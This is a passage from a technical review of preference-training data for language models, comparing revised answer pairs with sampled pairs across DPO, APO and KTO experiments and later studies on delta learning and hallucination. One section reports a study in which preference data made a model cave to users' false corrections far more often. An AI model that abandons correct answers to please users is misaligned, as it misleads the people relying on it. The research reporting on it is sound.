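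This second objection is reasonable for the stronger-model SFT run, which gained 6.99 points while its answers grew by 1,883 characters. It explains much less of the lead of sampled pairs, since answers grew by 386 characters in the best sampled-pair run, compared with 520 for revised pairs. MixEval-Hard and AlpacaEval 2 may measure different things. Revised pairs could be better than sampled pairs for teaching a model to get facts right but no better for making its answers appealing, although the reviser's instructions covered both.

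### Picking the best of 18 checkpoints

The headline figures are inflated because they come from the checkpoint that scored highest on the test. If all 18 checkpoints of a run were equally good and their scores varied independently by chance, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best score would be about 2.7 points above the average. Real checkpoints differ in quality and their scores are not independent, but some of the 7.65 points are surely due to luck. Researchers usually guard against this by choosing a checkpoint with one set of questions and reporting its score on another. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues could have done this, since they tested every checkpoint on both versions of the test, but their table gives the best score on each version separately.

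Both datasets had the same number of chances, so this selection doesn't automatically favor revised pairs. The averages don't involve this selection, and revised pairs still lead on them with APO-zero, by 2.9 points on the June version and 2.2 on the August version. If each dataset instead uses the loss that gave it the best average, which is APO-down for the sampled pairs, the lead is 1.3 points on both versions. However, the averages include early and late checkpoints that no developer would use.

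AlpacaEval 2 is a fairer test in one respect, because its scores weren't used to choose the checkpoints. It was too expensive to run on every checkpoint, so D'Oosterlinck and colleagues averaged the scores of the two that did best on MixEval-Hard. If we also choose the loss by its MixEval-Hard score, we get APO-zero for both datasets, and the AlpacaEval 2 gains are nearly equal, at 5.08 points for revised pairs and 5.51 for sampled pairs.

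There were also no repeated runs. The standard deviations in the paper, such as 1.98 points for revised pairs with APO-zero in June, measure how much the score varied between epochs of one run. They don't measure how much the result would change if the same training were repeated with the data in a different order.

The limited number of questions also adds uncertainty. The June version has 988, so a single score has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The standard error of the gap between two models depends on how often they disagree. If they disagree on a quarter of the questions, it is also about 1.6 points, so a lead of 3.0 points is a little under two standard errors.

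### Which questions the model got right

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also break down the June scores by the benchmark each question came from. The table shows the three benchmarks that supply the most questions, together two thirds of the total. The scores are percentages, and both trained models were trained with APO-zero.

| Source | Questions | Before training | Revised pairs | On-policy sampled pairs |
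|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 267 | 34.3 | 49.2 | 42.4 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 231 | 43.7 | 39.0 | 42.0 |
| DROP (reading and counting) | 167 | 50.2 | 58.7 | 64.3 |
| All 16 sources | 988 | 41.5 | 49.1 | 46.1 |

About half of the improvement from revised pairs came from TriviaQA. This gain is weak evidence that GPT-4 Turbo's corrections taught the policy new facts, because the off-policy pairs also raised the TriviaQA score, to 43.7%, and models weaker than the policy wrote most of the preferred answers in those pairs. Training probably changed how the model answers trivia questions, for example by making it commit to an answer more often, at least as much as it changed what the model knows. The best model from each of the four datasets also did worse on MMLU than the original policy.

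Multiplying the scores by the number of questions gives revised pairs a lead of about 29 correct answers over on-policy sampled pairs. The three largest sources account for only about two of these, because the deficits on MMLU and DROP nearly cancel the advantage on TriviaQA. The rest come from the 13 smaller sources, many of which test common sense or mathematics. Revised pairs led on eight of the 13 and tied on five. This consistency is encouraging, but the 13 sources have only 323 questions in total, and the model trained on revised pairs was the best of 90 checkpoints for its dataset.

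### The same answers without the pairing

In an appendix, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues split each pair into two training examples, one labeled good and the other bad, and trained on these with the original version of KTO and with a version of APO-zero for single answers. The table again gives the gain of the best checkpoint, with June first and August second.

| Loss | Revised | On-policy sampled |
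|---|---|---|
| APO-zero, pairs | 7.65 / 5.95 | 4.65 / 5.35 |
| APO-zero, single answers | 1.40 / 3.20 | 4.35 / 5.60 |
| KTO, pairs | 2.15 / 4.65 | 2.45 / 5.05 |
| KTO, single answers | 3.75 / 5.80 | 3.50 / 4.85 |

The first two rows are surprising because the loss is almost the same in both. APO-zero has no term that compares the two answers, so splitting the pairs leaves the total loss over the dataset unchanged, apart from a constant, as long as good and bad examples carry equal weight. The main difference is that the two answers to a prompt usually end up in different training steps. This had little effect on the sampled pairs but removed most of the June gain from the revised ones.

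Putting a pair's two answers in different training steps may harm revised pairs more than sampled pairs because revised pairs share more text, an explanation that fits the theory behind them. When both answers are in the same step, the updates for their shared opening largely cancel, but when they are in different steps, one step raises the probability of the shared words and another lowers it, which adds noise to training.

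The KTO results don't fit this explanation. Splitting the pairs should have added the same noise there, but the gains from revised pairs rose on both versions of the test. Alternatively, results may vary widely from run to run, and the 7.65-point run may have been lucky. Repeating the paired and unpaired APO-zero runs several times would help settle this.

### Errors in the published table

The September 2024 preprint by D'Oosterlinck and colleagues reported the same June results for SFT on revised pairs and SFT on on-policy sampled pairs, with a best gain of 0.65 points and an average of −0.91. Two different datasets are very unlikely to match on both figures, so this was probably a copying error. The journal version, published in April 2025, gives 0.95 and −1.63 for the revised pairs. The other figures for revised and on-policy sampled pairs in this section come from the journal version.

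That version still has at least one error. For SFT on off-policy pairs, it lists a best June gain of −1.95 points and an average of −1.63, but the best of 18 scores can't be lower than their average.

Two rows for the stronger-model pairs also look wrong. With APO-zero, the average change was −2.72 points in June and −12.02 in August, while with APO-down it was −12.51 in June and 0.16 in August. Both tests used the same checkpoints, and in all 18 other runs the average was moderately higher in August. Swapping the two August entries would make these runs follow the same pattern. The APO-down model's answers also grew by about 10,000 characters, which suggests that it was the one that broke down.

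If the August entries are swapped, stronger-model pairs with APO-zero gained 1.65 points at their best checkpoint in August, instead of losing 4.85. They would still be well behind the revised pairs, which gained 5.95, but the evidence that they damage the policy would come mainly from the June questions and from DPO. None of these problems affects the comparison between revised and on-policy sampled pairs.

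### Related evidence since 2025

Nobody appears to have repeated the full four-dataset comparison in published work, but several later papers test parts of it. Their results are more consistent on the value of using the policy's own answers than on the value of small differences between paired answers.

Huang and Goyal come closest to repeating the stronger-model result. They used DPO to train LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct on pairs in which Gemma-2-9B-IT always wrote the preferred answer and the weaker Mistral-7B-Instruct always wrote the rejected one. The two models ended up below their starting points on six of eight scores. Huang and Goyal then relabeled the same pairs with a reward model, which reversed about 30% of the labels. LLaMA-3.2's length-corrected AlpacaEval score, 14.2% before training, fell to 10.3% with the original labels but rose to 20.0% with the new ones.

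Both datasets contained the same texts, so large differences between answers can't fully explain why the first one did harm. Always preferring the same model seems to matter more, either because some labels are then wrong or because the policy learns that model's style. The stronger-model pairs in the CLAIR experiment have the same weakness, and revised pairs have it to a lesser degree.

Huang and Goyal choose sampled pairs by both quality gap and distance, which can provide some of the benefit of small differences without a reviser. LLaMA-3.2 scored 24.8% on AlpacaEval with this method, up from 22.8% when the pair with the largest quality gap among five answers was chosen. LLaMA-2's score was almost the same with either method, and they suspect that its answers were already so similar that there was little to gain.

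*AIR* (2025), a study of how to build preference datasets, reports that the best pairs combine one on-policy and one off-policy answer. This is compatible with the poor result for pairs whose preferred answer came from a stronger model, because in *AIR* an annotator model scored the answers, so the off-policy answer did not have to be the preferred one. The best pairs also had a moderate gap between the two scores and a preferred answer that scored at least 8.

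Comparisons between on-policy and off-policy pairs can also mislead if different judges labeled them, as in the CLAIR experiment, where the off-policy labels came from UltraFeedback. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025) avoids this problem by having one ranking model, PairRM, label both kinds.

The evidence that rejected answers should come from the policy is more direct. *Rolling With Resistance* (2026) used DPO to change how language models behave as counselors. When the rejected answers were scripted ones that the policy would never have written, the implicit reward ranked nearly 80% of the training pairs correctly, but the policy's own answers did not change. DPO had widened the margin by making answers that the policy already avoided even less likely. The policy's behavior changed only after the researchers added its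 own failed answers to the rejected set. Revised pairs take their rejected answers from the policy, which gives them an advantage over off-policy sampled pairs. Stronger-model pairs do the same, though, so this can't explain why they did so badly.

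## Whether the small difference or the better answer produces the gain

When a stronger model revises an answer, the preferred answer becomes better than what the policy usually writes, the pair gains a gap in quality, and the two answers share much of their text. Any of these could produce the improvement from training, and each would call for a different dataset. If the quality of the preferred answer matters most, a developer should collect the best answers available and let the reviser rewrite freely. If the gap matters most, two mediocre answers will do, as long as one is clearly worse. Limiting the reviser to small changes is worthwhile only if the shared text matters too.

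The CLAIR experiment is evidence that the shared text helps, but its revised answers may also have been closer to what the policy would write. Other researchers have varied these properties separately, almost always in pairs that were not made by revision. Three of these studies trained the same policy, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter model that had finished SFT but not preference training.

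### The argument for better preferred answers

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that DPO learns mainly from the preferred answers, and that a wide gap helps mostly because it tends to come with better ones. For a given prompt, let $\pi_w(y)$ be the probability that a preferred answer in the dataset is $y$, and $\pi_l(y)$ the same for a rejected answer. If the two answers in each pair are independent of each other, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss is proportional to

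$$\left(\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

To see why, take any two answers $a$ and $b$. In the dataset, $a$ is chosen over $b$ with frequency $\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)$, and $b$ over $a$ with frequency $\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)$. DPO fits the difference between their implicit rewards to the log of the ratio of these frequencies, so the implicit reward of an answer must equal $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$ plus a constant.

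When $\beta$ is 1 and the reference model wrote the rejected answers, the formula reduces to $\pi_w$, and the policy learns to write exactly like the preferred answers. Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of those answers limits what DPO can achieve.

At the usual values of $\beta$, though, the formula sets no such limit. Suppose that answers differ only in whether they cite sources, and that 60% of the preferred answers, 40% of the rejected ones and 70% of the policy's own do so. Imitating the preferred answers would lower the policy's rate to 60%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the formula multiplies the odds of citing sources by $2.25^{10}$, or about 3,300, which raises the rate to 99.99%. Real training stops long before this point, but a policy can still learn to do something more often than either the preferred or the rejected answers do.

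### Testing the two answers separately

Pan and colleagues scored several answers to each prompt with a reward model and sorted them by score into five tiers. The table shows their results with prompts from UltraFeedback. The middle column gives the gain in points from raising the preferred answers from the second-lowest tier to the highest while the rejected answers stayed in the lowest. The last column gives the gain in points from lowering the rejected answers from the second-highest tier to the lowest while the preferred answers stayed in the highest.

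| Benchmark | Better preferred answers | Worse rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 10.7 | 2.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 6.1 | 3.5 |
| MMLU | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| GSM8K | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| IFEval | 0.9 | 1.4 |

Improving the preferred answers mattered far more than keeping the difference between the paired answers small on AlpacaEval 2, where a model judges the answers. Neither had much effect on GSM8K and IFEval, where a program can check the answers. With a smaller set of prompts from the Open Assistant project, improving the preferred answers mattered more on all five benchmarks.

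Both changes also widen the gap, so Pan and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison in which they kept the preferred answers identical and swapped only the rejected ones. Widening the gap by 1.6 points on the reward model's scale added 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, and widening it by 3.2 added 0.8. Raising the quality of the preferred answers by 2.2 points while holding the gap nearly constant added 8.7 points, and raising it by 3.0 added 7.1. This is good evidence that the quality of the preferred answer matters more than the gap, at least for a judge's scores.

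The source of the rejected answers seems to matter more than how bad they are. When Pan and colleagues mixed in rejected answers from the policy, so that 10% of the data was on-policy, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4. When the preferred answers were poor, the same change raised the score only from 25.8 to 27.7.

None of these experiments varied how much text the two answers shared, so their results are compatible with the case for small differences. Revising an answer is one way to get a better preferred answer. Pan and colleagues cite, as an example of their principle, earlier work that polished a policy's answers and trained on the polished versions.

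### What shared text could add

The formula depends only on the two distributions, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$. If a developer took several revised pairs for one prompt and shuffled the rejected answers among them, neither distribution would change, and the formula would predict the same policy. But shuffling would separate each revised answer from the original it shares most of its text with. The theory assumes that the pairing carries no information, so it can't show that the shared text is useless.

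Another of Pan and colleagues' results is more informative here. They analyze a form of DPO in which the preferred answers stay fixed while the current policy keeps writing new rejected ones. For small $\beta$, this is almost the same as SFT on the preferred answers, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The rejected answers nearly drop out because their gradients average to zero over everything the policy might write:

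$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y) = \sum_y \nabla \pi_\theta(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

In their tests, this form of DPO beat SFT on the same answers in nine of ten comparisons, but eight of those wins were by less than a point.

The averaging argument also applies to the first step of DPO on revised pairs. At the start, every pair has the same weight, and the rejected answers are samples from the current policy. The first step therefore points, on average, in the same direction as SFT on the revisions, whether or not the two answers in a pair are related.

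The text that the two answers share reduces the noise around that average. If the gradients of the two answers each have variance $V$ and a correlation of 0.9, their difference has a variance of $0.2V$. For unrelated answers the variance is $2V$, ten times as much. A small difference may therefore help mainly by letting the policy learn from fewer examples and pick up fewer accidental habits, rather than by changing what it learns.

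This equivalence with SFT weakens as the policy moves away from the one that wrote the rejected answers. In the CLAIR experiment, SFT on GPT-4 Turbo's own answers raised the score on the June questions, but DPO on the same answers lowered it.

### Two weak answers and a stronger policy

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) go further than Pan and colleagues' formula, proposing in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that the preferred answers needn't be good. A policy can improve by learning the difference between a weak answer and a weaker one, even when imitating the weak answer would make the policy worse.

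They first tried this with something easy to count, the number of bold section headings in an answer. The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

| Training | Headings per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

After training to prefer three headings to two, the policy turned almost every word into a heading. The formula predicts this extrapolation. A reviser that adds one heading to every answer creates the same kind of pattern, which could lead to the same result.

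In the main experiment, Geng and colleagues took the 271,000 prompts behind Tülu 3's preference data. Tülu 3's developers had used large models to answer the prompts and GPT-4o to judge the answers. Geng and colleagues instead used Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct for every preferred answer and the 1.5-billion-parameter version for every rejected one, with no judge. The table gives average scores over 11 benchmarks for the model that wrote the preferred answers and for Tülu-3-8B-SFT after DPO. Tülu-3-8B-SFT scored 57.2 before DPO.

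| Preferred over rejected | Model that wrote the preferred answers | Policy after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | Several large models | 63.0 |

The averages hide some of the 3B Qwen model's strengths. It scored 63.1 on the MATH benchmark, about twice the policy's 31.2, so better preferred answers could explain the policy's gain of 11.4 points there. They are less likely to explain the gain in instruction following. The Qwen model scored 64.0 on IFEval, below the policy's 71.3, yet training raised the policy to 78.6.

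To test whether a model can improve without seeing answers better than its own, Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of the 3B version. Its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the labels lowered the average to 63.2, and SFT on the model's own answers lowered it to 62.7. A gap in quality between the paired answers can therefore improve a model even when the preferred answers are no better than its own, but the effect was much smaller than in the main experiment. The model had already been through preference training, which may have left less to gain.

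The two answers in each of these pairs came from separate models, and nobody controlled how they differed. The results show that preference training can work well even when the differences aren't kept small. They don't show that small differences are useless, since Geng and colleagues had no revised pairs to compare with.

### Why the errors can cancel

Geng and colleagues explain the effect with a simple classifier, which assigns each input to one of two classes according to a vector of parameters. Its accuracy depends only on the angle between this vector and the ideal one. Training on the labels of a better teacher and against those of a worse one moves the student's vector in the direction $\theta_c - \theta_r$, where both teachers' vectors have length one. If $\alpha_c$, $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_0$ are the cosines of the angles that the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student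 make with the ideal vector, the student starts to improve when

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\, s$$

Here $s$ measures how closely the difference between the teachers' errors aligns with the student's error. The left side is positive whenever one teacher is better than the other, even if both are worse than the student. In high dimensions, unrelated errors are almost perpendicular, so $s$ is usually close to zero. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, 2,000 dimensions are enough for at least 90% of random teacher pairs to help the student.

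Real models trained on similar text are likely to make some of the same errors, so the assumption about $s$ may be optimistic. The proof also holds only for a limited amount of training, because the teachers' errors eventually harm the student.

If the student supplies the rejected labels, as the policy does in a revised pair, $\theta_r$ points in the same direction as the student's own vector. Subtracting it changes that vector's length but not its direction, so all of the initial improvement comes from the preferred labels, which agrees with Pan and colleagues' averaging argument. Delta learning relies on rejected answers from another model, so it does little to explain why revised pairs work.

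### How wide the gap should be

Geng and colleagues also trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on answers from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5, and results improved as the average gap between the paired models' ratings grew to about 0.55, then levelled off. The quality of the preferred answers mattered less, and using a stronger model to write them added little once that model was about as good as the policy.

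That seems to contradict Pan and colleagues, who trained the same policy. Much of the conflict may come from the benchmarks. Geng and colleagues average over 11 tests, most of which have right answers, while Pan and colleagues find their largest effect on AlpacaEval 2. Even there, the policy scored 36.1 when trained on the cheap Qwen pairs, close to the 36.5 that Pan and colleagues got with their best answers, although the two studies used different prompts.

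Two of the 21 datasets made the policy worse. In both, the 72-billion-parameter model wrote the preferred answers, and the 32B or 14B model wrote the rejected ones. The preferred and rejected answers both lost probability during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that the harm came from lowering the probability of rejected answers that were much better than the policy's own.

Curci and colleagues dispute the broader result. They trained six models on pairs that set Qwen3-4B's answers against Qwen3-0.6B's. Three got worse, and the other three either didn't improve or improved less than they did with mixed data, which came from many models and a judge. During training, the models ranked the two answers more accurately and by wider margins on the Qwen pairs than on the mixed data, which suggests that they were learning shortcuts. By contrast, when Geng and colleagues relabeled their best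 dataset with GPT-4o, a fifth of the labels changed, but the average fell only from 63.4 to 62.9. The studies used different policies and generators, and neither explains the other's results.

### Olmo 3 and an unwanted lesson

*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on a major family of open models, describes preference data built on delta learning. For the reasoning model, some good answers no longer helped as SFT data but became useful again when paired with much worse ones. The recipe differs somewhat from the one Geng and colleagues tested, because the preferred answers aren't weak. In the data for the 7-billion-parameter chat model, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answers for 125,000 pairs and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones. Another 125,000 pairs came from a pool of 23 models with GPT-4.1 as the judge, and 10,000 more were multi-turn conversations.

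In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that this data also taught the model to give in to users. They asked factual questions and, once the model answered correctly, told it that it was wrong. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time afterwards.

The pairs from the two fixed models caused most of the increase. Qwen3-32B gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Training on these pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, and training on them with the labels reversed produced 0.6%. Across 15 policies trained on different pairs of models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates explained about three quarters of the variation in the policy's rate. Pan and colleagues' formula contains the same ratio of preferred to rejected behavior.

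Reading the data would not have revealed the problem. Only 4% of the pairs had more than one turn, and a search found 11 in which the user corrected a fact, none of which was an example of giving in. Filtering out the 60,000 most suspicious examples had little effect. The two APO losses transferred the habit of giving in at least as strongly as DPO, while SFT on the preferred answers caused less than half of the increase.

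This is the best evidence so far for controlling the differences within a pair. Uncontrolled pairs can raise benchmark scores and still pass on a trait that no benchmark in the recipe measures. Blank and colleagues didn't test revised pairs, so it isn't known whether those would avoid the problem. A reviser could pass on its habits too, but it has fewer chances to when the answer keeps most of the policy's text.

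### Mixing the policy's answers with other models'

*AIR* varies the source of the answers while holding the distribution of quality gaps constant. Each prompt had four answers from the policy, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, and four from other models, and a language model scored all eight. Pairs with one answer from each source gave the best results, 1.4 points above pairs from other models alone and 2.6 points above pairs from the policy alone.

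A further experiment fixed which source supplied the better answer. The table gives the average score on three benchmarks.

| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Either source | The other source | 29.4 |
| Policy | Other model | 23.4 |
| Other model | Policy | 15.9 |
| No training | | 16.9 |

The worst arrangement paired high-scoring answers from other models with low-scoring ones from the policy. It should have been one of the best if only the quality of the preferred answer mattered. *AIR* offers two explanations. When one source always wins, the policy can learn to recognize the source instead of the quality, and when the policy's own answers always lose, DPO suppresses everything the policy normally writes.

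In revised pairs, too, another model's text is always preferred and the policy's is always rejected. The same is true of stronger-model pairs, which did badly in the CLAIR experiment when the loss compared the two answers. Revised pairs plausibly do better because most of what the policy wrote appears in both answers and so isn't penalized. This evidence is indirect, but it suggests that small differences should matter most when the policy supplies all the rejected answers. Pan and colleagues found such answers helpful when they made up only 10% to 20% of the data.

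The sizes of *AIR*'s other effects also support Pan and colleagues. Preferred answers that scored at least 8 on a scale from 0 to 9 beat those that scored 6 or less by 9.4 points on average, while a moderate gap between preferred and rejected answers beat a small gap by only 1.3 points and a large one by 5.4.

### Pairs that share a history

A developer can also control how two answers differ without a reviser, by having both continue from the same point. Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues (2025), in *Playpen*, did this with word games for language models, such as Taboo, in which one player describes a word without using certain others. After SFT on successful games, they trained Llama 3.1 models with DPO on two kinds of pair. Whole-dialogue pairs contrasted a successful game with a failed one that had the same starting position. Single-turn pairs shared the game's history up to one turn and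 differed only in that turn.

The score combines both how often a model finishes a game within the rules and how well it plays. "Known" means new rounds of the games used in training.

| Training | Known games, 8B | New games, 8B | Known games, 70B | New games, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4 | 24.6 | 37.2 | 47.4 |
| SFT | 40.1 | 22.5 | 53.6 | 54.4 |
| SFT, then whole-dialogue pairs | 32.3 | 19.5 | 36.9 | 45.5 |
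| SFT, then single-turn pairs | 33.3 | 21.0 | 38.7 | 50.7 |

Single-turn pairs did better than whole-dialogue pairs in all four columns, and on 12 of 14 measures when the tests of language, reasoning, knowledge and instruction following are included. But most of the leads were small, and the amount of data could explain them, since there were about 88,000 single-turn pairs and 10,000 whole-dialogue ones.

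Both kinds of pair also made the models worse at the games than SFT alone. Horst and colleagues suspect likelihood displacement, though they don't report the probabilities that would confirm it. Bad labels are another possible cause, because they treated every turn in a successful game as good. A player can make a poor move and still win, and the alternative turn might have been better. A shared history shows where two answers differ but not which one is right, whereas a reviser at least has to find a fault before changing anything.

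### How much a near-duplicate can teach

The most direct objection to using pairs of answers that differ only slightly comes from experimental design, the branch of statistics that studies how to learn the most from a limited number of measurements. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) applies it to a developer who can easily generate many answers but can pay people to label only a few pairs.

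They measure how much a pair can teach by how strongly its margin responds to changes in the policy's parameters. For a policy that scores answers by a weighted sum of their features, this sensitivity is

$$g = \beta\,\big(\phi(y_1) - \phi(y_2)\big)$$

where $\phi(y)$ is the list of the answer's features. Two identical answers give $g = 0$ and teach nothing. Let $\Sigma$ be the average of $g g^\top$ over the chosen pairs, and let $I$ be a matrix that records how much each parameter affects the policy's behavior. Han and colleagues prove that after $n$ labels, the trained policy falls short of the best possible one by an amount proportional to

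$$\frac{1}{n}\,\operatorname{tr}\!\big(I\,\Sigma^{\dagger}\big)$$

where $\Sigma^{\dagger}$ is a generalized inverse of $\Sigma$. They also prove that, up to a constant factor, no method can do better with the same choice of pairs. Halving every difference divides $\Sigma$ by four, so the developer needs four times as many labels for the same result.

The formula also gives a reason to doubt that changing one thing at a time is the best way to learn. The table gives the trace for a policy with two features that matter equally, where every difference has size 1, $\beta = 1$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. A lower trace means that fewer labels are needed.

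| How the pairs differ | Trace |
|---|---|
| In one feature at a time, half the pairs for each | 4.0 |
| In both features, independently | 2.0 |
| In both, with a correlation of 0.7 | 3.9 |
| In both, with a correlation of 0.95 | 20.5 |

If the two features vary independently, changing both at once needs half as many labels as changing one at a time. Changing one at a time needs fewer labels only when the features usually change together, with a correlation above about 0.71. Some ordinary preference data will have a correlation this high, for example when better answers are nearly always longer, but much of it won't.

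The objection is weaker for revised pairs than these numbers suggest, because Han and colleagues assume labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model. In that model, the better answer wins only 55% of the time if the rewards differ by 0.2, so labels for close pairs are unreliable. But when a reviser corrects a wrong date, the label is almost certain to be right, however similar the two answers look. Changing one word can also make a large difference to the features that matter.

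The goals also differ, because Han and colleagues want to learn how people value every feature, while a reviser wants to fix one fault and leave everything else alone. If a policy already handles tone and length well, it is an advantage for it to learn nothing about them.

Their experiments don't settle the question. Choosing pairs by this criterion beat arbitrary selection with GPT-2 Large on film reviews and with Pythia-2.8B on general conversation, but both models are old and small. The tests also didn't isolate the effect of distance or include any revised answers.

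The criterion is still useful for building a revised dataset. Edits that fix nothing add almost nothing to $\Sigma$, which is another reason to drop them. If all the edits correct dates, $\Sigma$ has large entries for that one feature and zeros elsewhere, however many pairs the dataset contains. A developer who keeps each edit small should therefore correct a wide variety of faults across the dataset.

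## Where revised pairs fail to transfer

A revised pair can pass every check and still barely improve a policy's answers to new prompts. The revision may be so unlikely under the policy that training never makes the policy likely to write an answer like it. The policy may learn the reviser's style instead of the correction. Or training may fix only the kinds of fault that the reviser edited, sometimes by teaching the policy to say less.

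### Corrections the policy would never write

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, argue that DPO can't teach a policy a correction that it would almost never have written itself. They start from the penalty for drifting away from the reference model, on which the DPO loss rests. For a given prompt, the penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

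$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$$

If the reference model gives an answer zero probability and the trained policy gives it a positive probability, the penalty for that answer is infinite. No finite reward can offset this, so the best policy never produces the answer.

Their second argument is that DPO's gradient shrinks as the margin grows. If a preferred answer starts out extremely unlikely, training can multiply its probability many times, which widens the margin and shrinks the gradient. The answer can still be far too unlikely for the policy to generate.

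Yang and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-1.5, an open model that takes images as well as text. GPT-4V checked the policy's answers to 4,800 prompts sentence by sentence, using a known good answer as a reference, and minimally corrected the wrong ones. Preference training alone hardly changed the average log-probability per token that the policy gave to 200 heavily revised answers.

The proposed remedy, on-policy alignment (OPA), is to run SFT on the revisions and the known good answers first. The resulting model is both the starting point and the reference model for preference training, so the revisions are no longer unlikely when that training begins. The full method, OPA-DPO, also adds two terms to the loss. One makes the answer depend more on the image, and the other, an anchor, keeps the preferred answers from losing probability.

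The table gives results on AMBER, a benchmark of image descriptions. Hallucination is the percentage of descriptions that mention something absent from the image, and coverage is the percentage of objects in the images that the descriptions mention.

| Training | Hallucination, 7B | Coverage, 7B | Hallucination, 13B | Coverage, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 51.6 | 31.8 | 51.9 |
| SFT only | 23.2 | 52.8 | 21.4 | 54.1 |
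| Preference training only | 22.6 | 48.0 | 27.5 | 50.4 |
| SFT, then preference training | 11.6 | 47.9 | 12.8 | 48.3 |

SFT followed by DPO works best, but the 7B results don't fit the claim that DPO needs SFT before it can learn from revisions. DPO reduced hallucination by 12.1 points on its own and by 11.6 points after SFT, so the effects of the two stages are roughly additive. The 13B results fit the claim better, since DPO reduced hallucination by 4.3 points on its own and by 8.6 points after SFT.

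The KL measurements also suggest that SFT and preference training have separate effects. For the 7B model, preference training moved the policy by an average of 0.039 per token without SFT and by 0.025 after SFT had made the revisions likely. SFT itself moved it by 0.276. A simple explanation is that SFT teaches the policy the corrections, while preference training mostly teaches it to avoid its own mistakes. That would also explain why the 7B model hallucinated a third less often even though the revisions became hardly more likely.

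### Why small edits are a milder case

The KL argument holds strictly only when a correction has zero probability, but a language model gives every token at least a tiny probability. Any correction is therefore possible if its reward is large enough.

Suppose again that the policy gives its original word a probability of 0.5 and the correction 0.001, and that the rest of the text is equally likely either way. The best policy multiplies the original odds between two answers by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in their rewards. To write the correction nine times as often as the mistake, the policy must raise the odds from 1:500 to 9:1, a factor of 4,500. With $\beta = 0.1$, this takes a reward difference of 0.84, which corresponds to a judge who prefers the correction only 70% of the time. Judges would prefer almost any real factual correction at least that often.

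A rewrite with 20 such words would need a reward difference of about 12.7, which means the judge would have to prefer it in all but about three in a million comparisons. The KL argument therefore becomes much stronger as the edit gets longer.

The gradient argument also holds for small corrections but not for long rewrites. With β = 0.1, if training raises the correction's probability from 0.001 to 0.5 and lowers the mistake's from 0.5 to 0.05, the margin is about 0.85, and the DPO gradient keeps 60% of its starting strength. But suppose a long rewrite has a log-probability of −300, while the policy's own answers of that length have about −75. Raising the rewrite to −270 gives it a reward of 3, which cuts the gradient to about a tenth of its starting strength, even though the policy is still very unlikely to write it.

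Yang and colleagues measured heavily revised answers, where their argument should hold best. But even a small edit can contain a word to which the policy assigns almost no probability, such as an unfamiliar name. A developer can find these cases by computing the policy's probability for each edited token before training, then run SFT on them first.

### Other tests of unlikely corrections

The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so the ratio of their probabilities for an answer is 1 however small both are. Every pair therefore starts with an implicit reward of zero and the same weight in the gradient. *P²-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) overlooks this when it repeats the gradient argument in a stronger form. It argues that when the reference model gives the preferred answer almost no probability, the implicit reward is enormous and the gradient vanishes.

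Their measurements are more useful. For each pair, they scored how strongly the untrained model already favoured the preferred answer. For the human corrections in the RLHF-V data, the score averaged −58.5 and was negative in 68% of pairs. They then had the model make its own pairs by describing each image twice, once with the important region enlarged and once with that region partly erased. For these pairs, the score averaged +12.4 and was negative in only 8.5%.

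A model that already favors the corrected answer has less to learn from it, so a negative score isn't necessarily a fault. Zhang and colleagues also keep only pairs whose two log-probabilities differ by an amount within a set range, and this filter may partly explain the self-made pairs' better scores.

On AMBER, DPO on the human corrections lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate from 36.4% to 34.5%, while the full P²-DPO method lowered it to 26.7%. But the full method also adds a second loss that ties the answer to the image. In the tests that removed this loss, the rate was 33.1%, only slightly better than with the human corrections, and the full method scored 29.3% rather than 26.7%. Most of the full method's advantage therefore seems to come from the added loss, and only a little from the more likely answers.

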